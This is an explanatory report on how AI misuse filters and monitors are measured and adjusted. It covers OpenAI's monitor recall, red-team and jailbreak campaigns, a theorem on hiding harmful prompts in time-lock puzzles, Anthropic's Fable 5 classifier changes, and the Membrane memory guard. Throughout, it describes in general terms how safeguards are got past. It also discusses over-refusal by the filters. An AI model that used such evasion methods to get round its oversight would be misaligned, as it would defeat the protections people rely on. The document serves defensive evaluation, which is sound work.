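The reasoning monitor had a harder test of borderline cases and attacks that had got past an earlier version, all labelled by biology experts, so its recall on ordinary misuse is probably higher than the 83.8% measured here. The precision figure is also hard to apply to live traffic. If half of the test set was harmful, the monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless conversations, but these may have been mostly borderline. OpenAI acknowledged that it had favoured recall and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

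GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with the same monitor, and OpenAI repeated the old figures without testing it again. For GPT-5.6, in 2026, OpenAI tested the two stages together on a new set of cases from live traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. Because the tests differ, the rise from 83.8% to 94.8% doesn't show a trend. Even if the tests had been identical, readers couldn't tell whether the monitor had improved or only become stricter, because the new results don't include precision. OpenAI describes the reasoning monitors on both GPT-5.6 and the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as comparable to GPT-5.5's.

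The GPT-5.6 results also give separate recall figures for prompts and responses. In biology, the monitor caught 87.7% of harmful prompts and 89.7% of harmful responses. In cybersecurity, it caught 74.9% and 79.8%. Overall recall is higher, at 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, presumably because a conversation counts as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the response. If the two checks missed conversations independently, overall recall would be 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the response apparently adds less than one percentage point, so the two checks mostly miss the same conversations.

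### What attackers find

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Unlike a fixed test set, it shows how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The table lists the main campaigns for which OpenAI has given numbers. FAR.AI is a research group that tests safeguards, and Gray Swan runs a platform where people compete to break them.

| System | Attackers | Effort | Result |
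|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 people with biosafety-related PhDs | 179 submissions | 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | 40 hours | Three attacks got past some layers, none past all |
| GPT-5 | 19 people with biology PhDs | About 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 with practically useful content |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes (0.98%) |
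| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 80 hours | No attack got high-quality answers past all layers |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | Best attack worked on 10% of cyber tasks, then 0% after fixes |

Many of these successes got past the main model's refusals but not the filter. According to OpenAI, its monitor would have blocked all three useful reports on GPT-5. OpenAI also reviewed 60 examples from the Gray Swan campaign and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

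With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 completed 83.0% of the cyber tasks under the automated attack, nearly the same as without any jailbreak. The safeguards reduced this to 10.0%, and further fixes reduced it to zero. But OpenAI had already studied this attack, so the result doesn't show how the system would handle a new one.

A campaign that finds nothing leaves the same uncertainty as a clean audit. If successes come at a steady average rate, 80 hours without a success is still consistent with a rate of one every 27 hours.

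The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has had more success, according to OpenAI's system cards. In four rounds of testing before the launch of ChatGPT agent, the institute found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI patched them all. On GPT-5 it found several jailbreaks that beat the model's own refusals, and one also got past every other layer. On GPT-5.6 it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and they did not appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

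These hours probably understate the time an outsider would need. The institute had the exact wording of the policy, the monitor's written reasoning and immediate feedback on the monitor's decisions. Its testers also didn't have to worry about losing their accounts. But criminals can spend longer than a testing round lasts and share what they find. The institute's success in cybersecurity is consistent with the monitor's lower recall there.

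Four private organisations later attacked GPT-6 Astra with similar but more limited access. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to get forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that helped with exploit development through its own automated searches, and it added protections against them.

Bug bounties extend the search for weaknesses beyond hired testers. OpenAI launched one alongside ChatGPT agent, asking selected researchers for a single jailbreak that worked on a whole series of biology questions. A successful claim proves that a weakness exists, but an unclaimed prize is weaker evidence that none does, because few capable people may have tried or someone may have kept an attack secret.

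### A theoretical limit

Even unlimited testing and patching may not produce a filter that stops every attack. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no efficient prompt filter can do so. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The filter has much less computing time than the main model.
- Its developers can query the main model during training, but the deployed filter has no full access to the model's internals.
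- Harmless users write a wide variety of prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a set amount of time to open, however many computers work on them.

The classic time-lock puzzle requires repeatedly squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use a shortcut. Cryptographers believe nobody else can, but they haven't proved it.

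Ball and colleagues construct a main model that can find and open such puzzles inside ordinary-looking prompts, and then obey the harmful request locked inside. The filter doesn't have time to open them, so it can't tell these prompts from harmless ones. Whatever its threshold, on these prompts

recall ≈ false positive rate.

Its ROC curve is a diagonal line, so it would have to block about 90% of the harmless prompts to catch 90% of the harmful ones.

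The theorem proves that such models can exist, but not that any current model is one. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a model that opens hidden puzzles. In practice, a filter is vulnerable wherever the main model can understand something that the filter can't. A company widens this gap when it upgrades the main model but keeps a small filter.

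The theorem doesn't cover some filters, such as probes, which use the main model's activations. It also doesn't cover a filter as capable as the main model, although Ball and colleagues ask why a company with such a filter would still need the untrusted main model.

A separate theorem covers output filters and holds even if the filter has more computing time than the main model, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to judge. Weapons instructions clear enough for a novice to follow are probably closer to that easy case.

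A filter can be useful without catching everything if it makes misuse slow and risky. Suppose a harmful project takes 20 steps and the filter catches 80% of attempts at each step, independently. The attacker would need about 20 / 0.2 = 100 attempts, and the filter would flag about 80 of them. That would probably be enough for the company to review the account. With a universal jailbreak that always works, the attacker would need only 20 attempts and trigger no flags. This is why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, where it expects serious misuse to take dozens to hundreds of turns.

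For the constructed model, a filter can't increase the effort an attack takes in this way, because the hidden prompts take about as little computation to write as harmless ones. The theorem doesn't show whether a filter can do so for other models, or how much effort it would add, so companies still have to measure that by testing.

### Does blocking less mean missing more?

To compare moving a threshold with improving the filter, suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve with the same spread. Let d be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Then

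d = z(recall) − z(false positive rate),

where z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(97.7%) = 2. The table gives the recall of two such filters.

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| d = 3 | 75% | 46% |
| d = 4 | 95% | 82% |

If a company only moves its threshold, it stays in the same row and can reduce false positives only by missing more harmful content. Improving the filter moves it to a lower row. If it goes from 75% recall in the upper row to 82% in the lower one, it catches more harmful content with a tenth of the false positives. It could instead keep the 1% false positive rate and raise recall to 95%, or keep recall at 75% and cut the false positive rate to about 0.04%.

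When a company publishes both error rates, the same formula can help separate the two kinds of change. The best public series covers how OpenAI's main models refuse biology requests, measured without the external filters. The last column applies the formula to figures from the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards.

| Model | Unsafe answers to severe requests | Harmless requests refused | d |
|---|---|---|---|
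| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 15.2% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2.2% | 4.9 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, unsafe answers fell by more than half, but needless refusals doubled and d stayed the same. This looks like a stricter threshold on a model that was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-5.5 then refused far fewer harmless requests with almost no increase in unsafe answers. Astra gave fewer unsafe answers and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5.

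The bell curves are a rough assumption, and d is sensitive to small errors when a rate is close to zero. The pattern is still clear enough to show that both error rates can fall together over several versions. Each test needs checking separately, however. OpenAI says Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, but its needless refusals rose slightly on this biology test.

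A test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gives a less favourable result. Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted it to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% for Sol. By the same formula, d was about 2.6 for Astra and 2.7 for Sol, so on this test Astra was stricter than Sol but no better at separating the two kinds of request. If 1 biology request in 1,000 were harmful, Astra would block about 220 more harmless requests than Sol for each extra harmful one it caught.

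However, the two systems may not have had the same layers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that OpenAI's biology filters were off during the assessment of Sol. If the comparison uses results from that assessment, some of the difference comes from adding filters rather than from the new model.

For external filters, the clearest improvement is the exchange classifier described earlier, which reduced both refusals and successful attacks.

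In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both errors without retraining any model. Their system, built at Intel, adds safety instructions to the prompt, screens requests with keyword rules and checks the answers. A language model suggested changes, and the team kept a change only if it reduced at least one error without making the other noticeably worse. In the first experiment, this rule and basic safety limits ruled out nine of the eleven suggested changes.

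With the system in place, GPT-5.3-Codex's needless refusals on 290 new test items fell from 13.3% to 5.3%, and its unsafe answers fell from 2.3% to 1.9%, but neither change was statistically significant. In a later test on six models, the system significantly reduced unsafe answers for only the two weakest. An earlier version had made GPT-5.3-Codex less safe, because instructions meant to prevent needless refusals also worked as permission to help with harmful requests.

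Two simpler changes worked better. Marking outside documents as data, so that the model was less likely to follow instructions planted in them, stopped every such attack on all six models. In an earlier round, this had reduced unsafe answers without increasing needless refusals. The other change was to clean up the text before applying the keyword rules. The rules had flagged 38.7% of attacks in their original wording but only 0.4% after simple disguises. Cleaning up the text raised detection of the disguised attacks to 45.8% without flagging more harmless requests. But a flag didn't predict whether the model's answer would be safe, so better detection in this system may not have prevented much harm.

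Many evaluations can't show whether a system has improved because they report only one kind of error, either missed harmful content or blocked harmless requests. All six campaigns in the red-teaming table measured attacks. One also recorded 25 needless refusals, but none measured how often the same safeguards blocked harmless requests. The GPT-5.6 monitor results have the same gap. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores against jailbreaks may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Of the OpenAI results discussed here, only the 2025 monitor figures, the biology refusals and SecureBio's test cover both kinds of error.

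## What happened when one company moved its thresholds in public?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that it admitted were stricter than ideal. It tightened the cybersecurity filter within a month, then loosened the biology filter in August and the cybersecurity filter in September. The company reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks and 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. Its announcements don't include matching figures for harmful requests that the filters let through.

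Anthropic didn't publish the thresholds either. It described which requests it wanted to block, and most of the changes after launch came from new rules and new training data. It didn't say that any of the changes consisted only of moving the cut-off on an unchanged classifier.

| Date in 2026 | Rules | Classifier | Fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Cover offensive cyber work, most biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development | New, with an unusually wide safety margin | Opus 4.8 |
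| 11 June | Limits on AI development become visible | No change described | Opus 4.8 for these requests too |
| 1 July | No change announced | Retrained to block a reported bypass | Opus 4.8 |
| 7 August | Allow more health, teaching and clinical questions | Retrained on new data | Opus 5 for biology |
| 1 September | Allow searching source code for vulnerabilities | Updated, still with a wide margin | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology |

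Google's change to its developer filters, described earlier, was easier to follow. The filters' default went from blocking content rated medium or high to blocking none, and customers could still choose the old setting. Fable's users can't choose a threshold, so they can only infer a change from what the filter blocks.

### A deliberately strict launch

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which has some of the filters removed and which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. In April the company had considered a model of this class too dangerous for general release. The public version followed less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

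In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable quickly, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The company later estimated that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The strict filters greatly limited what biologists and security staff could do with the model, but launching with them let people in other fields use it sooner.

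Early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Like other flag rates, this one includes correct flags, and it doesn't measure how often someone like a virologist would see a fallback.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted this approach because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become better at laboratory science. For example, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need this ability, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

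Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. This was mainly a policy choice, because even a classifier that recognised the subject perfectly would have rerouted a student's homework. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the filter covered a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions", but still considered Fable 5 obviously the best model available.

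The cybersecurity filter was a cascade of a probe and a classifier, like the one described earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives one direct measure of its recall. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, or 99.3%. The runs covered only 41 different flaws, and nobody was trying to evade the filter. The filter took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, so an agent could do a fair amount of work before then.

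Results from tests with attackers were more mixed. Anthropic's automated attacker could make up to 400 attempts and rewind whenever the filter blocked it. It completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get several harmful steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably complete long tasks. Their testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model.

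The launch announcement also cites a bug bounty in which over 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, most of that testing was on Opus 4.8 with similar filters. The part that tested Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful, so the bounty is weaker evidence about Fable 5 than 1,000 hours of testing on that model would be.

### The safety margin

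Anthropic explains its cybersecurity filter with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. A filter with no safety margin would start blocking where requests become ambiguous. Anthropic adds a margin by moving the boundary towards the harmless end, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than for any earlier model.

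The margin helps the filter catch harmful requests that someone has disguised. Suppose every clearly harmful request gets a logit of at least 3, and a disguise lowers the logit by 2. A threshold of 2 misses the disguised requests that started between 3 and 4, while a threshold of 1 catches them all. But the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request with a logit between 1 and 3, and a disguise that lowers the logit by more than 2 can still succeed.

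After Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that its classifiers try to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
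| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow |

The prohibited category includes some work that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can avoid detection. Anthropic prohibits this work because it helps attackers far more than defenders. In the high-risk category, whether work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the text of a request often doesn't show either. A better classifier therefore can't solve the whole problem, and Anthropic relies on access programmes for legitimate users.

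Anthropic would prefer to allow most requests in the low-risk category but deliberately blocks many of them, which makes its false-positive figures harder to interpret. A count that includes these blocks could be much higher than one that includes only blocked benign requests.

The boundary between the two dual-use categories can also move without anyone rewriting the rules. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk only if other widely available models can't find it, so the same request can become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. A classifier trained on earlier examples would then be applying an outdated boundary.

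Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, has the same moving baseline. The company's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have rated as severe if it led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

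### Limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 notified users when its biology and cybersecurity filters switched models, but at launch it gave no notice when it limited work on frontier AI development, such as building systems to train large models or designing specialised chips. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a classifier could also stop people who ignored the terms.

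The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights and consistent with its views. However, it calls the limits on AI development the "damaging part of the safety story".

Hidden limits make a product harder to trust because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or a safeguard interfered. Researchers who compare models could also unknowingly publish misleading results. The argument for hiding a limit is that a visible one helps people learn to get around it. A company that makes a filter visible may therefore have to block a wider range of requests to keep the product equally safe.

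On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic changed these limits to a visible fallback to an Opus model. It also revised the system card, partly to clarify that the limits were no longer a different kind of safeguard from Fable's others. The company still wanted to restrict the same kind of work, so the main change was in what happened after a flag.

The effect of a flag still depends on how someone uses the model. Anthropic's own apps switch to another model automatically, but developers who use the standard programming interface have to turn on fallback or write code for it. A false alarm can therefore lead to a slightly weaker answer in one product and no answer in another.

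### A bypass, a suspension and a stricter filter

The export controls described earlier led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after its launch. The controls were a response to a bypass in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic disputes that this was dangerous. When it repeated the tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had only got into the safety margin and hadn't unlocked anything that Fable alone could do.

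Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with this classifier, which also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

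The company's own reasoning implies that the new classifier blocked more harmless work to stop something weaker models could also do. One defence is that a bypass inside the margin reduces the room for error, and attackers might build on it to reach something worse. But the model was offline and the company was working closely with the government to restore it, so the need to resolve the dispute probably mattered more than any estimate of the two error rates.

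The 99% figure is also recall on only one known technique, measured after Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognise it. It doesn't show how often the classifier would catch a different technique, so the company opened a programme for security researchers to report new ones.

### New rules for biology

The August update changed the biology policy itself. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. Most of this follows the procedure for constitutional classifiers described earlier.

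Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it could give healthcare professionals more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The company defends these remaining limits by arguing that medical research often resembles weapons work. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. People planning harm can use this resemblance to pass off their project as ordinary research.

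Anthropic said in August that the change had reduced all biology-related fallbacks across its products by 85% in its tests. In September it said the 85% was the reduction in how often the filter fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two reductions would be the same only if nearly all the earlier fallbacks came from such questions. If a large share came from professional research, which the filter still blocks, the overall reduction would be smaller than the reduction for elementary questions.

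Neither version shows how much total fallbacks fell. If biology fallbacks made up half of a product's total, an 85% reduction in them would lower the total by about 43%. If they made up 5%, as they might in a coding product, the total would fall by about 4%. The same update could therefore have affected users of different Anthropic products very differently.

By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for biology. Under the cost rule, a stronger fallback model makes false alarms less harmful, but it also weakens the case for rerouting because it gives more help with harmful requests.

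This may be why Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity. When Anthropic tested whether the models could build exploits for an old version of Firefox, Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If flagged cyber requests went to Opus 5 instead, an attacker would lose much less capability, unless Opus 5's own filters blocked the request.

### Fable 5.1 and vulnerability finding

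Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that the model can now search for software vulnerabilities but still can't write exploits for them.

Under the new rules, Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The earlier rule depended on whether other models could find the same flaw, which a classifier can't easily determine from a conversation. A classifier can usually detect whether the user has supplied source code, so the new rule is probably easier to enforce accurately, as well as more permissive.

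It also allows much of what had caused trouble in June. In later tests by Gray Swan, the company that ran the bug bounty, an automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic didn't count this as a failure, because its policy now permitted both. The attacker didn't get any working exploits.

The announcement states the 60% figure, like the 85% one, in two ways. In one place it says the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and in another it says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. These are different measures, because interventions also include correct blocks.

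Either way, the figure reflects both a change in the rules and an improvement in the classifier. Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times, 40 of them on source-code searches that are now allowed. The new rules would remove those 40, and the improved classifier would need to avoid only 20 of the other 60 to bring the reduction to 60. If source-code searches had caused only 10 of the interventions, the classifier would need to avoid 50 of the other 90. Anthropic confirms that the new rules account for part of the reduction but doesn't say how much.

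The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline, which Anthropic describes as "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If this means the July classifier, some of the reduction may only reverse the extra coding flags that classifier introduced. A comparison with the launch filter would avoid this problem. Anthropic makes one in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, where it expects significantly fewer false positives than at launch, but the 60% figure doesn't appear to refer to that comparison.

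Although there were fewer interventions, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, apparently wider than Opus 5's, because the model was better at cyber tasks. A company can widen its margin and still block less if it also allows more kinds of request or trains a classifier that makes fewer mistakes.

To measure the effect on defensive work, Anthropic took cyber-related conversations from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model select those that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. All the models were tested on the same conversations, so this result is better evidence than the 60% figure for the claim that the filter now interferes less with harmless work. It still depends on the language model's judgement of which conversations were purely defensive.

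Customers had a commercial reason to welcome the changes. Joseph Perla, who founded a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the release as an attempt to keep customers by addressing such complaints. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time. The changes fit both that plan and a response to commercial pressure, which can lead a company to make its filters more accurate or just more lenient.

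### Did more harmful content get through?

For biology, the published evidence barely shows whether the update led to more misses. Anthropic checked that its August classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not report recall before or after the update. The 85% reduction in fallbacks could have come with no additional misses, or with a few very serious ones.

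There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's filters on a collection of harmful examples and reports that they "fully saturate this evaluation", meaning they had no room left to improve on it. This result rules out a large drop in recall on that kind of example, but a small drop, or a weakness to attacks that the collection doesn't contain, could have gone undetected.

Changing the policy also changes what counts as a miss. Once the rules allow searching source code for vulnerabilities, a filter that lets such a request through has made no error, even if the person asking is an attacker. Recall can therefore stay at 100% while attackers get more help. To know whether the new policy is safe, Anthropic would have to measure the harm from the requests it now allows, not just how accurately the classifier enforces the rules.

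The best comparison of the two versions used Anthropic's automated attacker. The company improved the test, replaced some tasks, and reran it on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The two were about equally hard to break. This suggests that the filter did not become much easier to evade when Anthropic reduced interventions, although an automated attacker may miss approaches that skilled people would find.

People also tested Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by combining its harmless-looking answers with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results by themselves, but doesn't report testing this. Another company, 10a Labs, tried over 6,700 prompts and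 got nothing an attacker could use.

Gray Swan's automated attacker also asked for information in ordinary conversations, and got useful answers to none of 100 harmful queries and 2 of 100 dual-use ones. Anthropic reports no comparable result for Fable 5, so these rates don't show whether the filter had become weaker or stronger.

Evidence from live traffic comes from a separate monitor, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude assesses each conversation after it has answered. The system adds a short instruction, and the model reports whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm was involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. This takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation.

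On Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both missed. They also don't measure the recall of the filters that block requests.

But Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Although Anthropic was adjusting Fable's filters during this period, the finding doesn't show that loosening them caused the misses, because self-assessment covers many kinds of harm that the filters never targeted. Anthropic could test this by applying the same monitor to comparable traffic before and after each update and publishing both rates.

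### What outside tests could measure

Outsiders could test Fable's filters directly, but their results went out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a June test of how often the filter blocked harmless multiple-choice questions in each subject of MMLU, a widely used academic exam for language models. The test used Opus 4.8 as a control. The paper describes its rates as only a snapshot, because Anthropic can change the classifier on its servers without changing the model. Anthropic changed the classifier within weeks, and in August it rewrote the rules for biology, one of the subjects where the launch filter was broadest.

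The filters also interfered with tests of the model's abilities. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also required 30 days of data retention, partly to find and reduce false positives, which led some evaluators to withhold their private test questions.

Anthropic's benchmark results show how large the distortion can be. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its filters on and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The filters probably account for most of the difference. Fable 5 scored 42.0%, below the 52.3% for Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable overall. Fallback to the older Opus 4.8 may be part of the reason.

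Scores also depend on how the tester treats a fallback. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. But Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero on any task where its filters intervened, while it had an Opus model complete the task when Fable 5.1's filters intervened. The 14-point gain therefore reflects a better model, different filters and more generous scoring.

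A similar problem affects a report that Fable 5 got worse after the July update. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* describes a drop of about 10 points since June on the Apex Sway benchmark, with the largest losses on tasks that involved monitoring software. The stricter coding filter could explain this, but the report is second-hand and doesn't separate fallbacks from Fable's own failures. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by recording which model answered each question and publishing two scores, one for all questions and one for those that Fable answered.

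## How do guards that learn from memory, and models that predict failure, compare with a fixed filter?

A guard that learns from memory can adapt to new attacks without retraining. One such guard let through far fewer attacks than fixed classifiers in its developers' tests, but it needs much more computing power, and attackers can tamper with its memory. Models that predict failure estimate whether the main model will answer correctly, not whether a request is harmful, and they become less reliable on unfamiliar data. The published evidence for both comes from benchmarks, not live traffic.

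### A memory of paired cases

A memory-based guard keeps its model fixed and learns by changing a store of past cases. Earlier guards of this kind stored only attacks or rules for refusing, so as their memory grew, they could block more harmless requests that resembled an attack. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that stores each attack together with a similar harmless request.

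Each entry in Membrane's memory describes an attack by its technique, the action requested and the harm intended. It also lists the conditions that justify blocking a request and the similar requests that the guard should allow. For example, an entry on persuasive requests about weapons blocks requests for operational detail framed as fiction or academic work, but allows requests to brainstorm safety measures. Membrane files entries by technique instead of topic, so one entry can help against the same technique on an unrelated subject.

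Membrane writes an entry in four steps:

1. The guard judges a harmful request and its harmless counterpart.
2. A reviewer, which can be another model, marks the result as correct, a miss or a false refusal.
3. A language model decides whether to create, update or delete an entry, or to leave the memory alone.
4. The language model writes any new text, and ordinary code rejects entries that have the wrong format, nearly duplicate another entry or exceed the limit of 200.

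When a new request arrives, the system converts it into an embedding and compares it with the embedding of each entry:

similarity = 1 − D / 2,

where D is the cosine distance, which runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. It retrieves the 15 closest entries, and a language model discards those that don't apply. The guard then judges the request with the best remaining entries in its prompt. It gives a verdict of safe or unsafe and no score, so a company can't make it stricter by moving a threshold. It would have to change the entries or the guard's instructions.

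### How well Membrane performed

Choi and colleagues tested Membrane on 320 harmful chatbot requests from HarmBench and 176 harmful agent tasks from AgentHarm. They disguised each with six published jailbreak methods and paired it with a harmless counterpart. They built Membrane's memory from separate examples, 80 pairs for HarmBench and 32 for AgentHarm, and kept it fixed during the test. The same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model served as both the main model and Membrane's guard.

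The table averages results over the six attacks. The last column uses the earlier bell-curve formula to estimate d, the distance between a filter's average scores for harmless and harmful requests. This estimate is only a rough guide for guards that give no scores.

| Test | Guard | Attacks let through | Harmless requests refused | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 | 46% | 3% | 1.9 |
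| HarmBench | WildGuard | 34% | 12% | 1.6 |
| HarmBench | GuardReasoner | 28% | 7% | 2.1 |
| HarmBench | RAD (uses memory) | 36% | 3% | 2.2 |
| HarmBench | Membrane | 11% | 4% | 2.9 |
| AgentHarm | TrustAgent | 6% | 80% | 0.7 |
| AgentHarm | ShieldAgent | 21% | 53% | 0.7 |
| AgentHarm | GuardAgent (uses memory) | 22% | 53% | 0.7 |
| AgentHarm | AGrail (uses memory) | 42% | 31% | 0.7 |
| AgentHarm | Membrane | 30% | 10% | 1.8 |

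On AgentHarm, three of the other guards let through fewer attacks than Membrane, but only by refusing more than half of the harmless tasks. The four other guards have nearly the same d, so they seem to differ mainly in strictness. Membrane separated harmful tasks from harmless ones better than they did.

Membrane's results varied widely between attacks. On the HarmBench attack it handled worst, it let through 22.3% of harmful requests (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 27.2%) and refused 6.1% of harmless ones (4.0% to 9.3%). On the AgentHarm attack it handled worst, it let through 53.2% (45.9% to 60.4%) and refused 14.0% (9.7% to 19.9%). It stopped all 320 examples of another attack, but the interval includes miss rates of up to 1.2%. These intervals cover only random variation in which requests were tested, not the effect of attackers adapting to the guard.

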